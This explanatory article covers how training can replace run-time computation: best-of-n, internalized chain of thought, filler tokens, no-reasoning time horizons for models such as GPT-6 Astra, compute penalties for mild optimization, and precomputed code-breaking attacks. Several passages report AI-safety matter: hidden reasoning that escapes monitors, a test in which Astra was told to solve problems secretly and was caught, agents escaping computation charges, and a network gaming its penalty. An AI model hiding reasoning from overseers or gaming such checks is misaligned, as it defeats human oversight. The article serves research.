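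Selection at run time can also add to selection in training. Suppose a developer allows 16 drafts per answer, but the model already imitates the best of 64 under the same reward model. The result approximates best-of-1,024, although the draft count is only 16. By the formula, the result lies 5.93 nats from the original model, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16 alone.

Selection at run time has two safety advantages over a distilled copy. First, it makes any answer at most n times as likely as before, so a harmful answer that the original model gives once in a million times appears at most 16 times in a million under best-of-16. Training guarantees no such limit, because an error in the weights can make a rare answer common. Second, an operator who notices over-optimization can reduce n for the next question, whereas a distilled model stays over-optimized until someone retrains it or restores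 earlier weights.

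## Language models that answer without written reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, its chain of thought, before it answers. Each token of this text takes another forward pass, so longer reasoning means more per-decision compute. OpenAI's o1 did far better on science and mathematics questions than GPT-4o, its likely predecessor. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, this improvement came from training that let the model reason for longer before answering, and it took little extra training compute.

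Training can also shorten the reasoning. Distilling best-of-n replaces many drafts with one, and a similar method can replace many written steps with none.

### Removing the steps a few at a time

In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) used a method they call stepwise internalization to teach small language models to multiply long numbers without showing any working. To multiply 12 by 34, a model that shows its working writes 48 + 360 and then 408. It writes each number backwards, starting with the units, because that order is easier to learn.

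Training begins with complete solutions. Let $x$ be the problem, $z_1, \dots, z_m$ the tokens of the working and $y$ the answer. The first stage minimizes

$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_1, \dots, z_m \mid x).$$

Later stages delete the first $s$ tokens of the working and minimize

$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \dots, z_m \mid x).$$

The number $s$ increases by eight with each pass through the training data until no written reasoning is left. At each stage, the model has to produce the next part of the solution without the tokens that previously preceded it.

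Deng and colleagues used GPT-2 Small, a model with 117 million parameters, and compared this method with two alternatives:

| Digits in each number | Tokens of working | Accuracy with written working | Trained on answers alone | Stepwise internalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 46 | 100% | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 74 | 100% | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 148 | 100% | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 246 | 100% | 0% | 99% |

The model cannot have memorized the products, because its training set contained only 808,000 of the roughly $8 \times 10^{17}$ pairs of nine-digit numbers. On these problems, the internalized model was 11 times as fast as the model that writes out its steps.

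The written steps therefore helped during training, although the finished model never writes them. Other training data can also teach multiplication. Deng and colleagues cite a GPT-2 Small model that learned to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits from a mix of shorter and longer problems.

These savings require a lot of training compute. Removing 246 tokens at eight per pass takes about 31 passes through the data, or 25 million worked examples. With half the working present on average, those examples contain about 4 billion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. Each later multiplication saves 246 tokens, so it would take roughly 50 million multiplications to save as much compute as the removal stages used.

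### Where internalization failed

GPT-2 Small could not internalize all the intermediate steps in calculations with 11-digit numbers. A version that still wrote out some of the steps was more than 70% accurate and four times as fast as the version that wrote out all of them.

Training was also fragile. It failed when Deng and colleagues removed 16 tokens per pass instead of eight, and gave much worse results when they removed tokens from the end of the written reasoning rather than the beginning. They suspect that early steps are easier to internalize because the model can spread the computation over the whole input, while late steps depend on earlier results and leave only a few positions for the computation. With a faster removal schedule, one run could succeed and another fail even if they differed only in their random seed.

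The method recovered less of the benefit on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems in words. The last column shows how much of the gap between direct answers and written reasoning it closed:

| Model | Written reasoning | Trained on answers alone | Stepwise internalization | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 41% | 13% | 30% | 61% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 44% | 17% | 35% | 67% |
| Phi-3 3.8B | 74% | 28% | 31% | 7% |
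| Mistral 7B | 68% | 38% | 51% | 43% |

Internalization may have worked better for multiplication because multiplication always follows the same procedure, whereas each word problem needs its own sequence of steps. That difference does not explain why Phi-3 gained so little.

### Training on the final answers

A simpler method removes the intermediate text all at once instead of gradually. Researchers had Meta's open model Llama-2-70B-chat answer questions using intermediate text. They kept the answers that were consistent across repeated attempts, then trained the same model to give those answers directly, without the intermediate text.

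One task was to join the last letters of several words. The original model got 30.0% right when it answered directly and 44.5% when it first rephrased the question. After distillation, it got 98.0% right when it answered directly. Training the model on its own direct answers, filtered in the same way, raised accuracy to 69.5%, so much of the gain did not come from rephrasing.

In another task, the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after a series of people had or had not flipped it. Direct answers were 56.1% accurate, rephrasing the question first raised this to 77.2%, and the distilled model reached 75.7%. The method also worked for choosing the better of two chatbot replies. The original procedure listed criteria, scored the replies on each and combined the scores, which took five to six times as much computation as judging directly. The distilled model produced four tokens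 and agreed with human judges more often than the procedure it had learned from.

The method failed on GSM8K, where a model trained on 7,461 answers, only 57% of them correct, did poorly without written reasoning. Deng and colleagues had about 50 times as much data, 378,000 problems with worked solutions. The two experiments also used different models, so comparing them does not show whether the missing reasoning steps or the smaller, noisier data caused the failure.

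### Length penalties

Developers can also shorten reasoning in reinforcement learning by charging the model for each token. A simple version gives an answer with $n$ tokens of reasoning the reward

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{correct}] - \lambda n,$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If $\lambda$ is 0.00001, cutting the reasoning from 4,000 tokens to 1,000 raises the reward by 0.03. Training then favours the cut as long as accuracy falls by less than three percentage points.

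This reward is the same however the model saves tokens. *SIM-CoT* (2025) notes that written reasoning often contains redundant steps. A model can save tokens by no longer checking the same sum three times, which cuts wasted computation without moving any work into its weights. It can also save them by learning to do two steps in one pass, which amortizes some of its reasoning.

One way to tell whether the model has internalized steps or only dropped redundant text is to make it answer immediately, before and after the training. Its immediate answers should become more accurate if it has internalized steps and stay about as accurate if it has only dropped text. Practice on more problems could also improve immediate answers, so the test needs a comparison model trained on the same problems without the steps.

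Stepwise internalization passes this test for nine-digit multiplication, with 99% accuracy against 0% for the comparison model. The translation experiments with Qwen3.5 are harder to interpret because the drop in tokens after training with written reasoning could mean that the model reasoned more concisely or that it had internalized some of the steps.

### How many steps fit in one pass

A transformer processes each token through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed. If a network has $L$ layers, a calculation in a single pass can therefore be at most $L$ layers long. Writing a token lets the network feed a result back into the first layer. After $n$ written tokens, the first token of the answer can depend on a chain of up to

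$$L(n+1)$$

layers. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers. With 246 tokens of working, the chain behind the first digit of a product can be 2,964 layers long, and without working it can be only 12. The internalized model gets some of this depth back while it writes the answer, because it uses one pass per digit and can read the digits it has already written.

Filler tokens, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300, are placed between the question and the answer and carry no information about the problem. Because they are fixed in advance, the network can process them all at once. They therefore give it more positions in which to compute without lengthening the chain of sequential computation. A comment on Redwood Research's blog explains that the network can compute partial results at the filler positions, which the pass that produces the answer can then use. Filler placed before the question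 would not help, because computation at a position cannot use later tokens.

Filler should therefore help most with problems that split into independent parts. In $(77 + 56) - (35 \times 23)$, the network can compute the sum and the product at the same time, but it needs both results before it can subtract. Repeating the question may also help because the network can use the whole question when it processes the second copy, but only the preceding words when it processes the first.

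Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* proposes a way to measure the limit on serial steps, building on a definition from researchers at Google DeepMind. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation in a model that does not pass through something people can read, such as a written token. It is meant to indicate how much step-by-step reasoning a model could do without writing it down. However, it depends on the network's design, not on what the network has learned. GPT-2 Small has the same depth before and after internalization, although its accuracy on nine-digit multiplication without written steps rises from 0% to 99%.

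Some newer methods, including *SIM-CoT*, increase this depth by replacing written reasoning steps with latent ones, in which the model passes vectors to itself instead of words. Such a model can use many passes for a decision without writing any reasoning. It produces fewer visible tokens, but much of the computation still happens at decision time.

### Competition problems answered immediately

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and mathematics tests with filler than when they answered directly. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested newer models on 907 fairly easy competition problems, most of them from American middle-school and Hungarian high-school contests. Greenblatt showed the models ten solved examples in the prompt and asked for only the number, with no reasoning.

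| Model | Question once | Question five times | Filler counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2% | 51.2% | 51.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 37.0% | 42.3% | 44.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.1% | 39.4% | 38.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.2% | 22.4% | 20.8% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 9.7% | 10.1% | 10.3% |

One of the problems is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs. The answer is $7 \times 5 \times 3 = 105$, and Opus 4.5 got it right when given the question five times. It failed on another problem, which was to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11.

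The content of the filler hardly mattered. Opus 4.5 scored 50% with dots and 51% with meaningless Latin text. It scored 50.4% when the prompt left out the sentence explaining the filler, so that sentence does not account for the gain. Filler does not help every model. On generated arithmetic problems, Gemini 3 Pro scored 53.2% at baseline, 68.3% when the question was repeated ten times, and 31.8% with filler.

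*Reading Between the Dots* gives direct evidence that some models compute at filler positions. When the researchers replaced the internal states stored at these positions for one question with those from another, the answers changed accordingly. They studied Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 on tasks such as retrieving facts and combining numbers in parallel. In Greenblatt's arithmetic test, DeepSeek V3 improved by only 1.3 points with filler, which could be chance. A model may therefore be able to use filler on only some kinds of problem.

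Written reasoning helped far more than either trick. With a budget of 12,000 reasoning tokens, Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the competition problems.

To compare models on a common scale, Greenblatt estimated time horizons. Opus 4.5 first estimated how many minutes each problem would take a typical qualifier for the AIME, a difficult American high-school competition. A curve then relates the chance of success to the time $t$:

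$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}.$$

The horizon $h$ is the rated time at which the model solves half of the problems, and $b$ sets how steeply success falls on longer problems. With the question repeated five times, Opus 4.5 solved about half of the problems rated at three to four minutes. Greenblatt found that repeating the question lengthens the horizon by a factor of about 1.3 for models capable enough to benefit. The times are a language model's rough estimates, so they are more useful for comparing models than for measuring human effort.

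### GPT-6 Astra

The horizon rose sharply in 2026. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra had a horizon of 30.9 minutes on competition mathematics without written reasoning, compared with 3.6 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be too high if its training data included similar problems.

*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra on 37 sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and puzzles. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them. It failed too few tasks to constrain the fitted curve well, and the curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours on the 31 sets with short answers. To correct for this, the researchers added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which reduced the estimate to 18.7 minutes. Overall, they judge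 that the horizon is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

A reader objected that this assumption drives the result. The researchers replied that Astra already does badly on some much shorter tasks, such as sudoku, and that success without reasoning on tasks that take days would be surprising. When they varied the number and length of the imaginary sets, the central estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Even 13 minutes is above their earlier forecast, which was that the horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028.

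The 18.7-minute horizon is also only for 50% success. For 80% success, the same curve gives 1.5 minutes. Performance also varies widely between tasks. Without written reasoning, Astra solved 78% of chess puzzles, compared with 34% for GPT-5.5, but only 31% of sudokus, compared with 25% for GPT-5.5.

The raw scores do not depend on imaginary tasks. One of the 37 sets appears to be Greenblatt's competition problems without the ten used as examples. GPT-5.5 solved 39% of them when answering immediately, and Astra solved 77%. When Astra counted to 500 as filler before answering, its score rose 12.4 points to about 89.5%, close to what Opus 4.5 had achieved with up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

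Astra improved especially on tasks that need sequential steps. In one, the model must follow a chain of references, where each lookup gives the key to the next. GPT-5.5 got 63% right, while Astra made no mistakes, even on chains of ten.

These results do not show how much of the improvement came from training and how much from a larger or deeper network. The machine learning writer Raschka discusses rumours that Astra is a looped transformer (described earlier). Running the same $L$ layers $r$ times for each token gives a longest chain of $rL$ layers in one pass. If Astra works this way, some of the reasoning that earlier models wrote down may have moved into the loops, which use compute at decision time, rather than into the weights.

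OpenAI found that Astra also writes shorter chains of thought than GPT-5.6 Sol and more often leaves them empty or nearly empty. OpenAI concluded that Astra seems to need to put less of its reasoning into words. Astra's answers without written reasoning also improved, so its chains of thought are probably not shorter only because it cuts redundant steps.

The text a model writes before answering may have nothing to do with the answer. In one test, OpenAI asked Astra which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about something else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and a mug near a window, then answered correctly. A count of reasoning tokens would include that description as effort spent on the question.

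Harder problems still require written steps. OpenAI chose mathematics problems that take Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve, and told it to solve them secretly while working on a programming task. Astra could solve some of them, but a monitor with access to its reasoning and actions detected the extra work every time.

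## Agents that pay for their own thinking

Developers who penalize a language model for each token of reasoning mostly want to save compute. Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* (2022) proposed a similar penalty as a way to make an agent optimize mildly.

The proposal applies to embedded agents, whose thinking happens inside the world they act on, for instance as a program running on a chip. Such an agent's goal can refer to its own computation, just as it can refer to paperclips. If the goal subtracts a little utility for each unit of computation, at some point the agent does better by acting on the best plan it has found than by searching for a better one. It still maximizes expected utility, including the penalty for computation. Kinniment points out that thinking has downsides for animals too, and that people in experiments weigh mental effort against physical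 pain.

### When to stop drawing tickets

In Kinniment's toy model, a machine prints tickets. Each ticket costs $c$ and carries a random number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The player can buy as many tickets as they like but can cash in only the best one, for a payoff equal to its number. A ticket stands for a plan, its number for how well the plan does the task, and $c$ for the computation it takes to find and evaluate the plan.

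Suppose the best ticket so far is $b$. Another ticket helps only if its number $x$ is above $b$, and then it adds $x-b$. The expected gain from one more ticket is therefore

$$\int_b^1 (x-b)\,dx = \frac{(1-b)^2}{2}.$$

The player should stop once this gain is no larger than $c$, which happens when

$$b \ge 1-\sqrt{2c}.$$

To decide whether to keep buying, a player only needs to consider the next ticket. The best ticket so far never gets worse, so the expected gain from another never rises, and a player who shouldn't buy one more ticket shouldn't buy several.

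With $c = 0.02$, the player stops at 0.8. One ticket in five is above that, so the player buys five on average. The final ticket is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.8 and 1, with a mean of 0.9. The same calculation for other costs gives:

| Cost per ticket | Player stops at | Average number of tickets | Mean result | Mean result minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 50 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
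| 0.02 | 0.80 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.125 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Above a cost of 0.5, even the first ticket isn't worth buying.

With a search penalty of 0.02, the agent gets the same results as a quantilizer that picks at random from the top 20% of plans, but nobody had to build in the 20% rule. Kinniment suggests that this could make the mildness stable in an agent able to rewrite itself, because its way of searching already maximizes its utility. A satisficer lacks this stability because, as *Mild optimization* explains, it would probably accept turning itself into a maximizer as a good enough plan.

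### The same agent after training

Kinniment lists the role of training compute as an open question. Training matters a great deal in a simple extension of the ticket example that is not in Kinniment's post.

Suppose a developer trains the agent on the results of many earlier searches, until each plan it thinks of is as good as the best of 1,000 plans from the untrained agent. The deduction for each plan is still 0.02, because training changed the network's weights but not its size. The best of 1,000 random numbers between 0 and 1 averages $1000/1001$, or about 0.999. A second plan would be expected to add more than the 0.02 deduction only if the first scored below about 0.979, which happens less than once in a billion times. The agent therefore thinks of one plan, which scores about 0.999 on average, and loses 0.02 for thinking of it.

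Before training, the agent was charged 0.10 on average and got 0.90. Training cut the charge by four fifths and raised the optimization from 1.61 nats to 5.91, measured by KL divergence from the untrained agent's random plans. The untrained agent could have reached an average of 0.999 only by holding out for a plan above 0.998, which would have taken 500 plans and a charge of 10, ten times the value of a perfect plan. The charge would have prevented that search, but the trained agent still gets the same result.

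Raising the cost of thinking doesn't make the trained agent mild again. The untrained agent becomes steadily less selective as the cost rises to 0.5. The trained agent gets about 0.999 from its first plan at any cost below 0.999 and does nothing above that, so the designer can no longer use the cost to set an intermediate level of selectivity.

### Can a flawed charge protect itself?

Kinniment expects any real charge on thinking to have loopholes. Suppose an agent could avoid the charge by moving its computation to a machine that the charge doesn't cover. This plan would serve the agent's goal very well, but the agent is still charged for searching until it makes the move, so it takes the first plan that is good enough. If many ordinary plans are good enough, it will probably settle on one of them before it thinks of using the loophole. Even a flawed charge could therefore reduce the risk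 that the agent exploits the flaw.

The ticket model illustrates the size of this effect. Suppose one plan in 1,000 is an escape and the agent isn't specifically looking for escapes. At a cost of 0.02 per plan, it would choose an escape in about 0.5% of decisions. At a cost of 0.0002, it would search longer and choose one in 4.8% of decisions.

Kinniment sees two weaknesses in the argument. First, the risk adds up. If each decision carries a 0.5% chance of escape, the chance of at least one escape is 39% after 100 decisions and 99% after 1,000, and an agent that has fully escaped the charge goes back to maximizing. Second, a partial escape lowers the charge for thinking, so the agent searches harder and becomes more likely to find the next escape. A small change in the charge or in the agent's expected gain could therefore change its behaviour suddenly.

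An agent that knows escapes exist might also search for one deliberately. In the example, finding one would take 1,000 plans on average and cost 20. Thinking would then be free, so each later decision would be worth almost 1 instead of 0.80. The agent would gain overall if it expected to make more than about 100 further decisions. The self-protection argument is therefore more convincing for agents with short tasks than for long-running agents.

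Training can weaken the protection as well. If training rewarded escapes like any other high-scoring plan, an agent whose every plan is the best of 1,000 would have a 63% chance of thinking of an escape on its first attempt.

### Delegated computation and a charge on time

Like the car-painting agent described earlier, an agent penalized only for its own thinking could build another agent to do the work, as a reader of Kinniment's post objected. A designer who extends the penalty to everything the agent creates must decide where the agent's responsibility ends. Kinniment describes the difficulty as holding an agent responsible for the thinking of its helpers and successors without also holding it responsible for all future human thinking.

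It is also hard to penalize the computation an agent uses to choose a plan without penalizing the computation it uses to carry the plan out. Kinniment expects a practical penalty to cover all of the agent's computation. This would favour simple plans as well as short searches, and a designer couldn't adjust the two effects separately. It might also lead an agent to shut itself down. If an agent worked through puzzles of increasing difficulty, it would eventually gain less from further work than it lost to the penalty, and its best option would be to stop computing.

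Charging for time avoids part of the delegation problem. Linda Linsefors proposed this in 2019, in a post that *Mild optimization* lists among the approaches to mildness. The agent chooses a finishing time $T$ along with its plan and maximizes

$$U(T) - \lambda T,$$

where $U(T)$ scores the state of the world at that time and $\lambda$ is the charge per unit of time. $U$ has an upper and a lower limit, so the agent never works longer than

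$$T_{\max} = \frac{U_{\max}-U_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

For example, if $U$ runs from 0 to 1 and the penalty is 0.01 per hour, the limit is 100 hours. Linsefors prefers physical time to a count of operations because the hours pass no matter which machine does the work. But the agent could do more computation per hour by using a thousand machines at once.

Penalizing an agent for the time it takes also rewards haste, which can be dangerous. In one objection to the proposal, an agent wants a part from a factory. Ordering it normally takes weeks, but the agent could get it sooner by threatening the world with nuclear weapons so that the workers never stop. The penalty also does not cover training time if the clock starts when a trained agent receives its task.

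### Networks that learn when to stop

Kinniment notes that researchers had already built networks that pay for computation, although to save compute rather than to make them mild. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a recurrent network decide how many times to update its state before answering. After each update, the network outputs a halting value, and it stops when these values add up to nearly 1. Its answer is an average over the updates, weighted by the halting values. Training minimizes

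$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \mathcal{L} + \tau P,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the errors, $P$ is close to the number of updates and $\tau$ is the price of each one.

One task was to say whether a list of 64 numbers contained an odd number of ones. A network limited to one update was wrong almost 40% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With adaptive computation and a penalty on computation of 0.03 or less, the average error was below 5%. Graves found the results quite sensitive to the penalty and saw no obvious way to choose it.

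Graves also describes a network that avoided a penalty on its computation. In one version, training penalized the expected number of updates, calculated from the halting values. The network assigned nearly all the probability of stopping to the first update, which kept the expected number low, but it continued computing. The last update then had only a small weight in the average, so the network made the numbers it produced there much larger, and they dominated the answer. Gradient descent found this loophole even though the networks were small and had no information about the penalty. Kinniment's self-protection argument does not apply to a case like this, because the loophole was found by the training process, whose own computation was not penalized.

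*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) penalizes a network during training when its distribution of stopping times differs from a chosen one, rather than for the amount of computation it uses. With a target average of 10 steps, the network learned to solve the odd-or-even task in about three. With a target of about one step, it failed. When the network was trained on lists with up to 48 nonzero entries and tested on lists with 49 to 96, it used more steps, about five, and was almost always right, while adaptive computation time did no better than chance.

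These tasks have a single right answer, so a network that finds it in fewer steps is more efficient but no milder.

### Atari agents that see the cost of a decision

Games with scores allow a better test because an agent can succeed to different degrees. In *Toward Agents That Reason About Their Computation* (*Reinforcement Learning Journal*, 2026), Orenstein, Chen and colleagues penalized agents for each decision in Atari video games.

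The new agent, Compute DQN, is based on DQN, a standard method in which a network learns the value of each action. The games run at 60 frames per second, and DQN makes a decision every five frames, or 12 times a second. Compute DQN chooses both an action and whether to repeat it for 5, 10, 20 or 40 frames. It uses almost no computation between decisions, and each decision reduces its reward by a fixed amount.

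For each game, Orenstein and colleagues set the penalty per decision equal to the average reward that a fully trained DQN agent earned per decision. An agent that played just like DQN would therefore have a net reward of zero. Compute DQN had to earn more reward per decision than DQN to have a positive net reward.

Compute DQN and DQN each trained for 40 million decisions. Compute DQN scored higher than DQN on 75% of 46 games and averaged 3.6 decisions per second, less than a third of DQN's rate. Its largest gain in score was 487%, in Amidar, and its largest loss was 30%, in Demon Attack.

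The equal training budget does not mean equal experience. DQN's 40 million decisions covered 200 million frames. Because Compute DQN skipped more frames between decisions, it went through 710 million in Pong and 1.34 billion in Freeway. Orenstein and colleagues found no sign that the games with the largest savings were also those with the largest gains in score. They also ran two further comparisons, one with a slower DQN and one with Rainbow, a stronger learning method:

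| Agent without a charge | Its decisions per second | Decisions per second with a charge | Games where the charged agent scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 12 | 3.6 | 75% |
| DQN, fixed slower rate | 4 | 3.6 | 61% |
| Rainbow | 12 | About 2 | 57% |

Part of the improvement over ordinary DQN therefore seems to come from deciding less often, and the rest probably comes from choosing when to decide. In Pong, the agent decides more often just before it hits the ball and less often while the ball travels towards the opponent. In Breakout, it decides more often as the ball speeds up and the paddle shrinks.

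### Milder or only cheaper?

The Atari agents used less compute, but there is little evidence that they became milder optimizers. Most of them scored higher than before at the standard charge. Each decision still used the whole network, so the charge reduced the number of decisions but not the amount of optimization behind each one.

Orenstein and colleagues also tried charges five and ten times as high. In Pong, the agents made far fewer decisions and kept their scores, much like the trained agent in the ticket example. In Breakout and Asterix, their scores fell, which looks more like the untrained ticket buyer accepting a worse result when tickets cost more. But a low score in Breakout may only mean the agent reacts too slowly and misses the ball. A direct test of mildness would count how often agents exploit a known bug that gives unlimited points in a game, with and without the charge.

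Penalizing an agent for thinking can even increase its optimization. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studied games that keep running while the agent plans, so the penalty for thinking is that the game has changed by the time the plan is ready. The planner works like AlphaZero and runs 32 simulations per frame. A small additional network chooses how long the planner thinks, from one to four frames, and the planner's policy plays without search in the meantime.

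An agent that chose how long to plan scored 2,370 in Pac-Man and 45.6 in Tetris, compared with 2,149 and 27.6 for the best fixed planning time, while using the same average number of simulations per frame. In Tetris, it learned to react at once when the board was nearly empty and to plan when the board was crowded.

### When the planning moves into the weights

The extended ticket example assumes that training takes over the work of searching. Labiosa and Hanna (2026) observed this in *When to Plan*, where an agent can either act at once, using a network trained to imitate a planner, or call the planner itself. Every action takes one unit of time, and planning adds half a unit for each step of the plan.

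Labiosa and Hanna first kept the network fixed after training it on half of the layouts in each game. In Box Push, a small version of Sokoban, the agent acted at once in 44% of its choices and requested a long plan in the other 56%. Its average total cost was 24.3 units, compared with 44.7 for the best fixed strategy. Like the untrained ticket buyer, the agent planned less when the cost of planning rose, even though the network chose worse actions in unfamiliar layouts.

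Labiosa and Hanna then let the network learn during the experiment, training it on the actions saved from each call to the planner. The agent planned less and less, and in all three games it ended up acting at once every time. By then it incurred no penalty for planning, and they report that it had converged to the best strategy. The earlier searches still determined its actions through the trained weights. Each game normally used only 20 layouts, so the network had much less to learn than it would in an open-ended task.

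A penalty on planning can also encourage this shift directly, because training then rewards an agent for planning less. In *Learning When to Plan*, Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to play Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Before each action, the model could write a new plan or continue with the old one. With a penalty of 0.001 or 0.005 per planning token, it wrote fewer and shorter plans, but its score hardly changed.

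Paglieri and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to plan within its weights. The scores would also hold up if many of the plans had become unnecessary by that stage of training. Either way, the penalty reduced visible planning without making the agent pursue less ambitious goals.

Penalizing planning can make an agent harder to supervise while leaving it just as capable, because it stops writing out its plans. The trained model followed human-written plans well enough to collect diamonds, which it never did on its own. Paglieri and colleagues consider explicit plans essential for understanding and controlling such an agent.

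## Code-breaking with computation done in advance

Cryptographers rate a cipher by how much computation an attacker needs to break it, so they have had to decide whether to count work the attacker does before choosing a target. A designer who penalizes an agent for the computation it uses to make decisions must likewise decide whether to count the computation used in training.

### Hellman's tables

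An attacker who knows one message and its encrypted form can try every key until one turns the first into the second. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a US government cipher from the 1970s, has 56-bit keys, so there are $N = 2^{56}$ possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. The attacker could instead encrypt one common message under every key in advance and look up the key later, but that table would need $N$ entries.

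*A Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off* (Hellman, 1980) described a method between these extremes. Its function $f$ encrypts a fixed message, such as eight blanks, under a given key and shortens the result to 56 bits, so the output can serve as the next key.

1. In advance, the attacker picks $m$ random keys and applies $f$ to each one $t$ times, which produces $m$ chains. The attacker stores only the first and last key of each chain.
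2. When someone encrypts the fixed message with an unknown key $K$, the attacker shortens the result in the same way, which gives $f(K)$.
3. The attacker keeps applying $f$ until the result matches the stored end of a chain.
4. The attacker goes back to the start of that chain and recomputes it up to the key just before $f(K)$. That key is usually $K$, and a test decryption shows whether it is.

Chains that reach the same key merge and cover the same ground from then on. To limit this, Hellman keeps $mt^2$ at or below $N$, where about 80% of the keys in a table are still distinct. One table then covers only about one key in $t$, so the attacker needs about $t$ tables, each with a different rule for shortening. The memory is $M = mt$ and the time per target is $T = t^2$. With $mt^2 = N$, this gives the trade-off curve

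$$TM^2 = N^2.$$

Doubling the memory cuts the time to a quarter. If time and memory are equal, each is $N^{2/3}$, or about 170 billion for DES. Building $t$ tables of $mt$ keys each takes $mt^2 = N$ encryptions, as many as trying every key once. In *Making a Faster Cryptanalytic Time-Memory Trade-Off*, Oechslin later halved the calculations per target by arranging the tables differently.

Hellman did not count the $N$ encryptions, because the attacker can do them "at the cryptanalyst's leisure", but checked that a real attacker could finish them. A machine costing about $4 million would take 1.1 years to build the tables and could then find 100 keys a day. Hellman put the cost at around $10 per key, compared with $5,000 for trying every key.

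The $10 excludes preparation. The machine would cost about $2,500 a day by Hellman's figures, so 1.1 years of preparation would cost about $1 million. Spread over all the keys the machine could find in five years, preparation adds $5.50 per key. An attacker who wanted only one key would pay the full $1 million, 200 times the price of an ordinary search.

### A week of preparation, then about a minute per key

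The Diffie–Hellman key exchange lets two computers agree on a secret key over a public line. Both use the same large prime $p$ and number $g$. One chooses a secret number $a$ and sends $g^a$ modulo $p$, the remainder after dividing $g^a$ by $p$. The other chooses a secret number $b$ and sends $g^b$ modulo $p$. Both can then compute the key, $g^{ab}$ modulo $p$. An eavesdropper who can work out $a$ from $g^a$ modulo $p$ can compute the key too. Finding $a$ is called the discrete logarithm problem.

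The best known method for large primes, the number field sieve, has four stages. The first three depend only on $p$ and build a database of logarithms. The last stage, descent, uses the number the eavesdropper intercepted.

In early 2015, Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues ran the method on 512-bit primes (*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, 2019). Many web servers still accepted these primes because US export rules in the 1990s had required weak encryption. Preparing for one prime took seven days and 89,000 core-hours (a core-hour is one processor core working for one hour). After that, finding a key took a median of 70 seconds on a 36-core server. With this attack, which they named Logjam, an attacker could trick a browser and a server into using the weak prime and then read the traffic between them.

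The preparation was worthwhile because 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. Adrian and colleagues also ran one stage for longer than necessary, because a larger database makes each later key faster to find. As in Hex, more work in advance reduced the work per decision.

Their figures for larger primes show how the balance changes:

| Size of the prime | Preparation | Each key afterwards | Keys that would take as much work as the preparation |
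|---|---|---|---|
| 512 bits | 10.2 core-years | 10 core-minutes | 530,000 |
| 768 bits | 4,920 core-years | 43 core-hours | 1 million |
| 1,024 bits | 6.1 million core-years | 30 core-days | 74 million |

The 768-bit figures come from a record computation by another team in 2016. The 1,024-bit figures are crude estimates that could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Even so, special hardware costing about $13 million could perhaps do the advance computation for one 1,024-bit prime in a year. At the time, a single 1,024-bit prime protected about 66% of servers for virtual private networks (VPNs), which carry private traffic over the public internet.

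Leaked documents show that the US National Security Agency could decrypt much VPN traffic. Adrian and colleagues argue that the process in the documents fits an attack of this kind, but they cannot rule out other explanations. Outsiders could see signs of the final step, which takes little computation, but could not directly observe any computation done in advance.

### Attacks that exist but that nobody can find

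Cryptographers commonly say that a system has 128-bit security if no algorithm that takes at most $2^{128}$ steps can break it with high probability. This definition covers every algorithm that exists mathematically, even if nobody could find it. It therefore covers a program with Hellman's tables already built in, even if nobody ever computes the tables.

An early version of the definition counted only running time, so it allowed even a program containing every answer. A later version also counted the length of the program. Bernstein and Lange (2013), in *Non-uniform cracks in the concrete*, showed that this change does not solve the problem. Their first example is AES-128, a widely used cipher with $2^{128}$ keys. An attack using $2^{43}$ of Hellman's tables, each with $2^{43}$ entries, takes about $2^{86}$ steps, after about $2^{128}$ steps of preparation.

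For P-256, a standard elliptic curve that can replace the prime in Diffie–Hellman, the attack also takes about $2^{86}$ steps. The preparation takes $2^{170}$ steps, about four trillion times as many as breaking one key in the ordinary way. Bernstein and Lange stress that this puts no user at risk, since these attacks would take more computation to carry out than the usual ones.

The result of the preparation can also be tiny. In another example, the attacker tries to distinguish AES output from random data by hashing it together with a fixed 24-byte string. Some string of that length should give the attack a success probability of about $2^{-61}$, which is very small but much higher than the usual assumptions about AES allow for such a fast attack. Finding the string would take about $2^{317}$ hash computations, and this work would not show in the program's length or running time.

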